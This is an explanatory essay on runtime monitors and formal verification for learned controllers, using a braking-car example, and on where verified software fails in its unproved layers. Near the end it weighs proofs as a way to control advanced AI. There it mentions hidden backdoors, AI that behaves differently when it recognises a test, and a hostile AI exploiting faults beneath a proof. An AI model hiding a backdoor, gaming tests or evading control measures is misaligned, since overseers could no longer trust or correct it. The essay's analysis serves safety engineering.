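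### What aviation standards require

The ASTM standard, F3269, applies mainly to drones. It requires designers to surround the unverified function with four trusted parts: a monitor, a switch, at least one backup function and an input manager, which checks sensor data for impossible or inconsistent values. Designers must determine the conditions in which both the monitor and a backup function are effective, and limit the system's use to those conditions. They must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and prevent harmful jolts when control switches between functions.

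ASTM recommends but does not require that designers keep false alarms to an acceptable rate, avoid frequent switching between controllers, and not use runtime assurance to excuse a badly designed function. It lets each project decide what rate is acceptable and how much rigour is necessary, and it does not demand a formal proof.

Following the standard does not guarantee approval, and regulators have not yet settled their rules for learned controllers. The European regulator, EASA, published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that also covers systems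 that operate with no person present and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many learned controllers.

The American regulator, the FAA, has preferred to learn from individual applications. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe an early application, a small neural network from Collins that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot makes the decision, so the network falls into a low-risk category. They also report that EASA would at first keep learned components out of the two most critical categories, and that experts had not agreed on a planned international standard's guidance for those categories.

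These restrictions make runtime assurance attractive, because designers could give the most critical responsibility to the monitor and backup controller instead of the network. Regulators may not accept this automatically. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that neither regulator relaxes its requirements just because a network is a small part of a larger system. A verified backup controller is a much stronger reason to relax them, but applicants will probably have to argue this case by case. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US research report that assessed runtime assurance, still calls for new standards and certification processes. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) explores how to assure a learned system in the most critical category, but includes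 a notice that it is not FAA policy.

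## Checking during operation that the proved model still fits

The monitor in the example car predicts the effect of each command by assuming that the brakes deliver 4 m/s². On a wet road they might deliver only 2 m/s². The proof is still correct for the modelled car, but it guarantees nothing about the real one. The monitor will go on approving commands that leave too little room to stop. Engineers therefore need a further check that compares the car's actual motion with the model.

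### Deriving the check from the proof

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive such a check from a model that engineers have already proved safe. They work in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine software with continuous motion. Its models are short programs that can contain differential equations. A model of the example car could look like this:

```
a := *;  ?permitted(a, d, v);
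t := 0;
{ d' = -v,  v' = a,  t' = 1  &  t ≤ T, v ≥ 0 }
```

In the first line, the controller picks any acceleration *a*, and the question mark discards choices that fail the permission condition. The last line lets the car move for at most *T* seconds, and never backwards. The whole program then repeats. Like Lean, KeYmaera X has a small kernel, but it relies on outside software for some of the arithmetic.

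Mitsch and Platzer's monitor takes each pair of successive measurements and checks whether, according to the model, the second could follow the first. They reject two obvious alternatives, waiting until the requirement *d* ≥ 0 fails and waiting until the invariant fails, because both detect the problem too late. The car has already hit the obstacle when the requirement fails, and the proof covers only states in which the invariant holds.

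To turn this into a formula, KeYmaera X tries to prove that the model has such a run, without knowing the measurements. It can't finish the proof, since some pairs of measurements don't fit the model. But along the way it replaces "any acceleration" with the recorded one and the differential equations with their solutions, until only arithmetic is left. The unproved remainder is the monitor. For the car, where a plus sign marks the later measurement and *t* is the time between the two, it consists of these conditions:

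- permitted(*a*, *d*, *v*)
- *v*⁺ = *v* + *at*
- *d*⁺ = *d* − *vt* − *at*²/2
- 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *T*, *v* ≥ 0 and *v*⁺ ≥ 0

If the car starts in an acceptable state and every pair of measurements so far has met these conditions, the car has behaved like a run of the model, so the safety proof applies to it. KeYmaera X also proves that the formula is correct, which is useful because people easily make mistakes when writing such formulas by hand, such as checking a limit only at the end of a cycle and not at the beginning.

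Mitsch and Platzer call this the model monitor. A controller monitor uses only the part about the command and runs before the command reaches the pedals, like the monitor in the Simplex architecture. If either check fails, a fallback that engineers have proved safe in the model takes over. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the main differences from Simplex are that the monitors come from the verified model, have correctness proofs, and cover the physical motion as well as the commands.

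In a simulated water tank, the controller adjusted the flow every two seconds. After four seconds it requested too much water, and the controller monitor replaced the request with an order to drain the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, the tank received extra water that the model didn't include. The controller monitor could not detect this because the command was acceptable. The model monitor detected it at the next measurement, and the fallback kept the tank from overflowing because the extra flow was small.

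Deriving controller monitors for four systems, including a cruise control and a ground robot, took 0.3 to 23.4 seconds. The formulas had 12 to 163 arithmetic and logical operations, few enough for a processor to evaluate in every cycle.

Real measurements never match equations exactly, so a monitor that required equality would trigger the fallback constantly. Engineers therefore model sensor errors and small disturbances as ranges and prove the model safe for all values in those ranges. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors don't reveal the full state.

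### Carrying the proof down to machine code

A ModelPlex monitor is a formula about real numbers that someone still has to turn into a program. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) automate this step and prove that it preserves safety.

VeriPhy builds a program that runs the untrusted controller, checks its command, substitutes the fallback if the check fails, and checks the next sensor readings. KeYmaera X proves this program safe, and a separate checker, verified in Isabelle, confirms the proof.

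The next step replaces each real number with a pair of 32-bit integers that enclose it. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. If the bounds on the example car's gap are 14.0 and 14.1 metres, the result of checking whether the gap exceeds the threshold of 14.02 is unknown. VeriPhy treats "unknown" as a failure, so the car would brake. Finally, CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness proof, translates the program into machine code for ARM or x64 processors.

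The combined theorem guarantees safety as long as the program reports no mismatch with the model and doesn't run out of memory. People still have to trust the cores of two proof assistants, the arithmetic solver, and the isolation that stops the untrusted controller from overwriting the monitor's memory. They also have to trust the sensors and their drivers, which is a substantial assumption because the laser sensor on the test robot detected obstacles only about 94% of the time.

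The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove towards it at up to 25 centimetres per second. It ran with a correct controller and with a deliberately faulty one that sped up near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it.

Bohrer and colleagues also loosened the check on the motion. Their proof requires only enough room for the rest of the control cycle, not an exact position, so the monitor tests only for that room. This reduces false alarms without weakening the theorem. If the check fails, the fallback is only a best effort, because the proof no longer describes the robot's surroundings.

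### Learning controllers

Both methods also work when the main controller is a neural network. For the simplified car of Prebet and colleagues, ModelPlex produces the familiar condition *p* + *Tv* > 0 for the network's chosen velocity. It also requires the controller to leave the position *p* unchanged. Checking this can detect faulty software that overwrites a stored measurement.

The same conditions can restrict a network during training. In Justified Speculative Control, the network may try only actions that the proof permits. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on this method and points out that ModelPlex requires engineers to specify a fallback for each system. According to *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), none of the earlier methods gives a formal guarantee once the assumptions about the surroundings fail. The paper proposes a first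 approach for when engineers can't settle on a single model in advance.

Ishii applied the idea to the Autoware driving platform. Its steering equations contain trigonometric functions that are difficult to handle in KeYmaera X, so he proved safety and progress for a simpler model and wrote the monitoring conditions by hand. He then checked whether recordings of simulated drives met these conditions. The car came within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres of its target position and 0.8 m/s of its target speed. Because the checks ran on recordings, they show how well the model fits Autoware but could not have stopped the car during a drive.

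### The example car on a wet road

Suppose the example car is travelling at 10 m/s and starts to brake 14.02 metres from the obstacle. On a dry road it needs 12.5 metres to stop. On a wet road where the brakes deliver 2 m/s², it needs 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres, so it reaches the obstacle at √(10² − 2 × 2 × 14.02), or about 6.6 m/s.

| Time since braking began | Speed according to the model | Real speed | Real gap | Gap needed to stop |
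|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 10.0 m/s | 10.0 m/s | 14.02 m | 25.0 m |
| 0.1 s | 9.6 m/s | 9.8 m/s | 13.03 m | 24.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 8.0 m/s | 9.0 m/s | 9.27 m | 20.3 m |
| 1.0 s | 6.0 m/s | 8.0 m/s | 5.02 m | 16.0 m |
| 1.7 s | 3.3 m/s | 6.6 m/s | 0 m | Collision |

While the car holds its speed, the model matches the real car, because brake strength has no effect until the car brakes. The mismatch first shows after one cycle of braking, when the car is 0.2 m/s faster than predicted. By then it has 13 metres left and needs 24 to stop. The monitor triggers the fallback, which is full braking, but the car is already braking fully.

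Measurement errors can delay detection further. If each speed reading may be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the change between two readings may be wrong by 0.2 m/s, which is as large as the difference the wet road makes in one cycle. The monitor may have to compare readings several cycles apart to be sure.

Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that a monitor may detect a deviation from the model only after the system is already unsafe. They therefore add a prediction monitor, which checks whether the system would still satisfy the invariant after the next cycle if its motion deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. Allowing for one cycle of weak braking adds only about half a metre to the car's required gap, but the wet road adds 12.5 metres because the brakes stay weak all the way to the obstacle. No monitor can guarantee safety without a limit on deviations from the model, and the fallback must also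 work for deviations within that limit.

The simplest remedy is to use a more conservative constant in the original proof. With *b* = 2 m/s², the gap needed for another cycle of full acceleration at 10 m/s rises from 14.02 to 27.02 metres. The car is then safe on this wet road, but on a dry one it brakes much earlier than necessary. The model should specify that the brakes deliver *at least* 2 m/s², because with exactly 2 the monitor will report a mismatch whenever the road is dry. This constant still does not cover ice, where a deceleration of 1 m/s² would require 50 metres.

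The car could also test its brakes early. If it brakes fully for half a second with 40 metres left, its speed falls to 9 m/s instead of the predicted 8, a difference that is easy to measure. It then has 35 metres left and needs about 20 to stop. The car has to brake hard in the test, because gentle braking at 1 m/s² would give the same result on both roads. The test also covers only the stretch of road where it takes place, and passengers and following drivers would dislike frequent tests.

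Lower speed helps because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. From 7.4 m/s, the car can stop on the wet road within 14.02 metres. But the dry-road formula also allows a smaller gap at lower speeds, so slowing down is not enough if the monitor keeps using it. At 7 m/s, the monitor would permit full acceleration until the gap shrank to 7.19 metres, and a car that started braking there would hit the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. The car therefore also has to keep a larger gap than the formula requires.

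### Checking a neural certificate near the current state

A proof can also be missing because a verifier could not finish it, which often happens when the certificate, such as a barrier function, is a neural network. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) check such a certificate during operation, and only around the states the system could soon reach.

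This saves a lot of work. A simple check that uses 100 points along each of six dimensions needs 10¹² points to cover the whole space but only about 100 to cover a single path. The system's exact path isn't known in advance, but over a short time the system stays within a fairly small region.

At each step, the monitor calculates this region from the current state, the equations of motion and the limits on the controller's commands, without needing access to the controller. If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor does nothing more. Otherwise, it finds the certificate's boundary between the current state and the unsafe one, where the function is zero. As in branch and bound, the monitor separately handles each piece of the space where the same neurons are active, so it can check the certificate's conditions there with simple inequalities. It then checks neighbouring pieces until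 it has covered the boundary within the region.

The monitor has to look far enough ahead to leave time for the fallback. The example car needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 10 m/s on a dry road, so its monitor has to look ahead 2.7 seconds, which is the stopping time plus two control cycles. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if each check finishes within one cycle, the monitor gives a warning before the system enters a region where the certificate fails.

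They tested this in a simulation of one satellite approaching another, with six variables and a control cycle of 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier, SEEV, proved two small certificates valid in 50 and 253 seconds and found that a third, with 16 layers, was invalid. It did not finish checking a fourth, with eight layers of 16 neurons, within two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

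| Time ahead | Warnings with the 8-layer certificate | Warnings with the 16-layer certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 5 | 5 |
| 8 s | 26 | 31 |
| 12 s | 63 | 68 |
| 16 s | 113 | 124 |
| 20 s | 164 | 181 |

These counts are out of 323 simulated runs from random starting states, although the 8-layer results omit up to 17 runs. The monitor gave no warnings for the two certificates that SEEV had proved, but it found faults in the one that SEEV could not settle. The results also show that an invalid certificate can be good enough for many individual runs.

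A longer horizon can lead to more warnings without the satellite being in more danger, because it covers a larger region and the fault may lie in a part the satellite would never have entered. The average check time also leaves some doubt about the timing, because the theorem requires every check to finish in time. Henzinger and colleagues note that checks may take longer near the certificate's boundary, where there can be many pieces to examine.

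The method wouldn't solve the wet-road problem either. It calculates the region from the same equations of motion, so if the brakes are weaker than those equations allow, the real car can leave the region the monitor has checked.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Perception networks need another kind of check, because no equation predicts the next camera image. A statistical monitor can compare each image, or the network's internal response to it, with the training data and warn if the difference exceeds a threshold. Zheng and colleagues propose using tests to set these thresholds.

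*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) sets thresholds in this way for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. A statistical tool ran a flight simulator from many starting positions and headings, concentrating on those near the border between success and failure. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the centreline, about half stayed within 40, and all within 50. During operation, a second tool checks the network's outputs against limits based on such results. One of its rules gives an alarm only if a large heading error lasts for about ten seconds, because the steering can correct brief errors. The case study also covers a camera partly blocked by dirt or an insect, a fault that would be hard to describe in a model of the aircraft's motion.

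Such a monitor's value depends on its miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of ordinary inputs it rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate. If a monitor in the example car had a false-alarm rate of 1% and checked 10 images a second, it would reject an ordinary image about once every ten seconds. The car could wait for five rejected images in a row before reacting, but at 10 m/s it would travel about 5 metres in that time.

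Both rates apply only to inputs like those in the test, and unfamiliar inputs are hard to collect in advance. The network can also give the right answer for an unfamiliar image and the wrong answer for a familiar one. A wet road may be familiar input for a network trained on many rainy scenes, even though braking is still weak.

For the wet road, a monitor trained to recognise rain would be more useful than ModelPlex because it can warn before the car brakes, early enough for the car to switch from the 14.02-metre threshold to the 27.02-metre one. The proof with *b* = 2 m/s² then covers the rest of the approach, provided the car is still at least 27.02 metres from the obstacle when it switches and the road is no more slippery than assumed. If the monitor misses the rain, the car keeps using the dry-road threshold and can still hit the obstacle at 6.6 m/s.

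## Finding what the proof leaves out

A monitor can detect that the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, but the monitor is also a program that can fail. Even if engineers have proved its logic correct, a compiler must translate it into machine code, which relies on a runtime library (ready-made code for jobs such as reserving memory), an operating system and a chip. The system also depends on the sensors that supply the chip's data, how the brakes act on a real road, and the people who repair the car or drive near it. Most proofs assume that some or all of these behave as expected.

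When researchers searched several pieces of verified software for faults, most of the faults they found were in these layers rather than in the proved code.

### The compiler

A proof about source code assumes that the compiler preserves the program's meaning. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that tests compilers by generating random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning.

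CompCert, the compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq, did much better but still had faults. Six of them were in the front end, the unverified part that first processes the C program. One made CompCert wrongly compare −1 with a small positive number, apparently because it treated −1 as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295. In the example car, such a fault could make the software treat a gap of −1 metre, just past the obstacle, as over four billion metres of free road.

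Two more faults came from the PowerPC processor description that the proof relied on. The description set no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits, so CompCert produced −44,432 where the lowest possible value is −32,768. The assembler, which performs the last step of the translation, rejected the code.

Yang and colleagues found no such faults in CompCert's proved optimisation stages, but found some in the same stages of every other compiler. After about six years of processor time, they could not make the newest version of CompCert produce wrong code. This is strong evidence for the proof, because the same method exposed wrong code in each commercial compiler within hours.

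A compiler can also preserve a program's results but change its timing. Cryptographic code should take the same time whatever the secret key is, or an attacker can learn about the key by measuring the delay. Bhargavan (2026) warns in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that clever compilers can make such code take different paths for different secrets. To rule this out, engineers have to analyse the machine code or measure how long it takes to run.

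Some verification tools add their own translation step. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a pipeline that converts cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, where AI systems complete the proofs. Lean's kernel checks those proofs but not the conversion. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines hax, which translates Rust into the proof language F*, and identifies three classes of mismatch between the original program and its translation. Running both versions on the same inputs can reveal such mismatches.

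### The runtime library

The clearest recent example of a fault in a runtime library comes from kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The program was lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

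In April 2026 the post's author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code had proofs, then told Claude to look for faults. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, tried more than 105 million inputs, and found two faults.

The more serious fault was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++ and has no proof. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes, but 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes could give the size of its compressed data as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The sum then wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved that many bytes and let the program read far more data into them. Attackers can often use such a buffer overflow to take control of a program. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 before 4.29.1, which fixed it on 14 April (Lean, 2026). The same request now produces an "out of memory" error.

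The other fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, which no theorem covered. The parser used the size stated in a ZIP file without checking it against the file's actual size, so it tried to reserve several exabytes of memory and crashed.

The fuzzers found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but this is limited evidence about the theorems, because Lean prevents most memory faults in programs without proofs too. Even the unverified parser had none of its own. Fuzzers also mainly detect crashes and memory errors, while the theorem is about getting the right data back.

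### The operating system and the network

Distributed systems keep copies of data on several computers so that the service survives if one fails. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three that had machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The researchers read the code and specifications and built tools that duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and simulated operating-system errors. They found 16 faults. Eleven were in the layer that connects the proved code to the operating system, three were in the verification tools and two were in the specifications.

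Most of the 11 bugs came from wrong assumptions about the network or the operating system. Verdi treated a single read from the network as a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived. It erased the old snapshot of its data before saving a new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. If the operating system could not open the snapshot, perhaps because too many files were already open, Verdi treated the snapshot as nonexistent and answered clients as if its earlier operations had never happened.

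One of the 11 faults involved code that Verdi's developers had generated from proved source. When a server had missed more than 500,000 requests, a function that listed them called itself once per request until it ran out of memory. The proof did not cover how much memory the function needed.

Fonseca and colleagues also spent more than eight months looking for bugs in how the verified systems implemented their protocols, the rules by which the computers agree on the data. They found none. In one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs among 555. They caution against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems had many more features and users.

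The connecting code usually has only a few hundred lines, so testing it thoroughly is practical. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for this testing, and it detects 13 of the 16 faults automatically.

The example car depends on its operating system to run the monitor at least every 0.1 seconds. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, 14.02 metres from an obstacle, and the monitor permits full acceleration. Another program then delays the monitor, so the next check comes 0.3 seconds later. By then the car has covered 3.09 metres and reached 10.6 m/s. Even with full braking, it hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s. Engineers can test for this by overloading the computer and recording the longest interval between checks.

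### The hardware

The operating-system kernel seL4 has proofs that reach down to its C code and, on some processors, to its machine code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what they leave out. On Arm processors, this includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code and about 1,200 more lines that start the system. The proofs also assume that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly and that the hardware works as described. The seL4 project adds that some properties are proved only for certain processors and configurations, so a carmaker has to check its exact version.

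Many devices, such as network cards, write directly to memory. A faulty driver could make one overwrite the kernel, so the drivers need verification too. A cosmic ray can also flip a bit in memory, even when the program has been verified. Engineers can test for this by deliberately flipping bits and checking that the car brakes safely.

Timing can leak secrets through hardware too. Two programs may share a cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. When the first program loads data, it may push out the second program's data, and the second can notice that its next access is slow. The second program can then tell roughly which memory the first used, even though the kernel never let it read that memory. seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover such timing channels. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) presents work towards proofs for a defence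 that includes dividing the cache between programs. Engineers can test such a defence by trying to pass a message between two isolated programs using only delays.

### Sensors, roads and people

Outside the computer there is no exact description to compare with. The controller's contract assumes that the measured gap is within 0.5 metres of the true one, but the laser on VeriPhy's test robot missed about 6% of obstacles. Engineers have to check the sensors against independently measured distances, in all the weather the car will drive in, and test the brakes on the road.

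People may change their behaviour because of the system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* considers an automated car that has driven a million miles safely. If other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, the safety estimate based on those miles may no longer hold, even though the car hasn't changed. The carmaker can detect this only by continuing to collect data after the cars are on sale.

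People can also make a correct system useless. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) state in *Provably safe systems* that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000, as an example of how badly critical infrastructure needs better security. But a lock that provably opens only for the right code gives little protection if anyone can guess it. Organisations can test for this by hiring people to try to break in.

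### How well the proved parts held up

Faults in verification tools and specifications are especially serious because they can make a worthless proof look valid. IronFleet's build tool read the Dafny verifier's report only as far as the count of zero errors, and missed a later line reporting that the solver had crashed. Whenever the solver crashed in this way, the build tool accepted any program, including one that asserted something false. A simple precaution is to regularly give the tools a false statement and check that they reject it.

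Fonseca and colleagues also changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it could carry out the same request twice. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification did not include protection against this and that they did not consider it part of the property they had proved.

A similar disagreement concerns libcrux, a cryptographic library from Bhargavan's company. In February 2026, Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026; latest version June) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. One of these mixed up the order in which different processors store a number's bytes, which caused decryption failures in Signal's software. If the car made the same mistake and read a two-byte number in reverse, a gap of 14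 metres would become 3,584 metres. The other four vulnerabilities were in specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant.

| Software | Faults found | Where they were | Record of the proved parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 8, plus a few crashes | 6 in the front end, 2 in the processor description | No wrong code from the proved optimisation stages |
| IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar | 16 | 11 in the connecting layer, 3 in tools, 2 in specifications | No protocol faults, one crash from lack of memory |
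| lean-zip | 2 | 1 in Lean's runtime, 1 in the archive parser | No memory faults |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 13 | 9 in unverified code, 4 in specifications and proofs | 4 wrong specifications or proofs |

Bhargavan's experience with an older library, HACL*, fits this pattern. It has 245,000 lines of verified source code, and Firefox and Linux both use code from it. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unverified connecting code, which is only about 1,800 lines long.

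These studies cover few systems, and their numbers depend on where people looked. But they support relying on a proof for exactly what it states and testing hardest where proved code meets unproved code.

Those tests need to include the whole system. In *SoK*, Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026) tried six automatic tools on known faults in zero-knowledge programs, which prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its private data. Together, the tools found 32 of 70 faults in isolated code, but only 11 of 56 in complete projects.

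### The case for proofs about advanced AI

A dispute about controlling AI systems more capable than people is also mainly about how much a proof can guarantee in the real world. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people could demand a proof before every dangerous action, because no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to build this requirement for proofs into hardware. Chips would run only programs that came with proofs, and drones and machines that make DNA would need a proof of safety before they operated. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, manufacture it and spread it with drones, and the lack of a proof could stop them at any of these stages. AI would discover useful methods and then turn them into ordinary programs with proofs, since Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect to verify large neural networks directly.

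*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a broader approach with three parts. A world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification in that model. In the car example, the three parts are the equations of motion, the requirement *d* ≥ 0 and a proof assistant. The verifier may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of proving that harm is impossible. Where people are unsure how the world behaves, the model should, if possible, allow for more outcomes than can really occur.

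The paper argues that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in the most capable systems. Testers may miss a fault or a hidden backdoor, and an AI may behave differently when it recognises a test. The paper cites bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. This shows the value of good models, although the engineers achieved a low failure rate and not a guarantee for each bridge.

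### Objections and replies

Critics say nobody has the world models such proofs would need. Physicists know the basic laws very precisely, but they can't use them to calculate how a new virus would affect a human body. Even with complete rules, the calculation would need data about the body's initial state that nobody can collect. Predicting people is harder still, because whether a chatbot's answer misleads someone depends on who reads it, what they already believe and where they repeat it.

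In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares demanding proofs that DNA is safe to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He thinks a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Something can be lost between what people want and the specification, between the specification and the program, and between the program and reality. He would rather ask what could go wrong and how.

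He considers neural networks too large to verify, but he thinks replacing them with ordinary verified programs would not remove the difficulty, because such programs won't match machine learning at the tasks it does best. Building only tools that answer questions would not help either, because someone could turn a tool into an agent by putting it in a loop that repeatedly asks what to do next and carries out the answer.

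Supporters reply that a proof doesn't have to simulate the world. The braking proof relies on an invariant, so it covers journeys of any length. Engineers can also design machines to be easy to verify, much as bridge builders choose structures whose strength they can calculate.

This is a good reply for cars and bridges, but it works for DNA only if the question is much narrower. Engineers could prove that a DNA machine's software refuses any order containing a sequence from a fixed list of known pathogens. That proof is about comparing text, so it needs no model of the human body, but it doesn't protect against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

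Some supporters want proofs for the software and hardware that an AI might attack, or that people use to contain it, rather than a proof that the AI itself is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list several such uses, including logins, private messaging and cryptocurrencies. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation has joined Signal and the organisation that develops Lean in Signal Shot, which Lean FRO (2026) describes as a public effort to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust code.

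AI has made this work more urgent. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that Mozilla used AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois wants proofs for critical components such as access control, because an attacker needs only one bug that the defenders missed. The faults in lean-zip and libcrux show that Galois is too optimistic in calling a proof of correctness "the last patch you need".

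### What cheaper proofs change

AI has sharply reduced the labour of writing proofs, which largely answers the objection that verification takes too much work. Critics reasonably asked why so few systems had proofs if proofs were so useful, and for much security software the main reason was that labour.

When proofs take less work, they can also cover more of the layers. Leip's proof about x86 machine code, for example, includes the C library. AI could plausibly extend proofs to Lean's runtime and device drivers, because people can state precisely what most of that code should do.

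But making a proof about a virus easier to produce does not add any biology to it, so the objections about missing rules, missing data and unpredictable people still apply. Most of the objection about the size of neural networks also still applies, although it matters less for a system like the example car, where checking the network's commands is enough.

Hatfield-Dodds is right that a world model moves the problem, but this can be useful when the new question is easier to answer. For the car, it replaces the question of whether the network is safe with questions engineers can answer on a test track, such as whether the brakes deliver 4 m/s². With DNA, however, the question of whether a sequence is harmless becomes whether the model of the human body is accurate, which is at least as hard to answer.

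Tegmark and Omohundro's argument doesn't establish that provably safe systems are "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI with general abilities), as their paper's subtitle claims. A hostile AI can't prove a false theorem, but it can get around a proof if it finds a fault in a layer that was assumed to be correct. Claude found such a fault beneath lean-zip in less than a day. Proofs still help defenders because they leave fewer places for these faults.

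### Unproved assumptions for the vehicle

For the example car, engineers should write down each assumption, make someone responsible for it, and choose a test that could show it to be false.

| Assumption | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The compiled monitor matches the proved formula | Monitor software team | Compare it with an exact calculation for millions of states, especially near the braking threshold |
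| The runtime library handles damaged data safely | Monitor software team | Fuzz the whole program, including messages that claim impossible sizes |
| The monitor runs at least every 0.1 seconds | Operating-system team | Overload the computer and record the longest interval |
| A memory error does not disable the brakes | Chip supplier | Flip bits deliberately while the car is braking |
| The measured gap is within 0.5 metres of the true gap | Perception team | Compare it with independently measured distances in rain, fog and low sun |
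| The brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² | Brake team | Stop the car with worn tyres on every permitted road surface |
| Drivers behind leave enough room | Road-safety team | Measure following distances before launch and every year afterwards |
| Mechanics realign the camera after replacing a windscreen | Service manager | Inspect a random sample of repaired cars |

If a test fails, the owner can repair the part or the engineers can change the model. Suppose the longest interval between checks is 0.15 seconds and nobody can shorten it. The engineers then set *T* to 0.15, which raises the gap needed for full acceleration at 10 m/s from 14.02 to 14.78 metres. The proof stays the same because it holds for any positive value of *T*, but the engineers must update the monitor's threshold before the car returns to the road.
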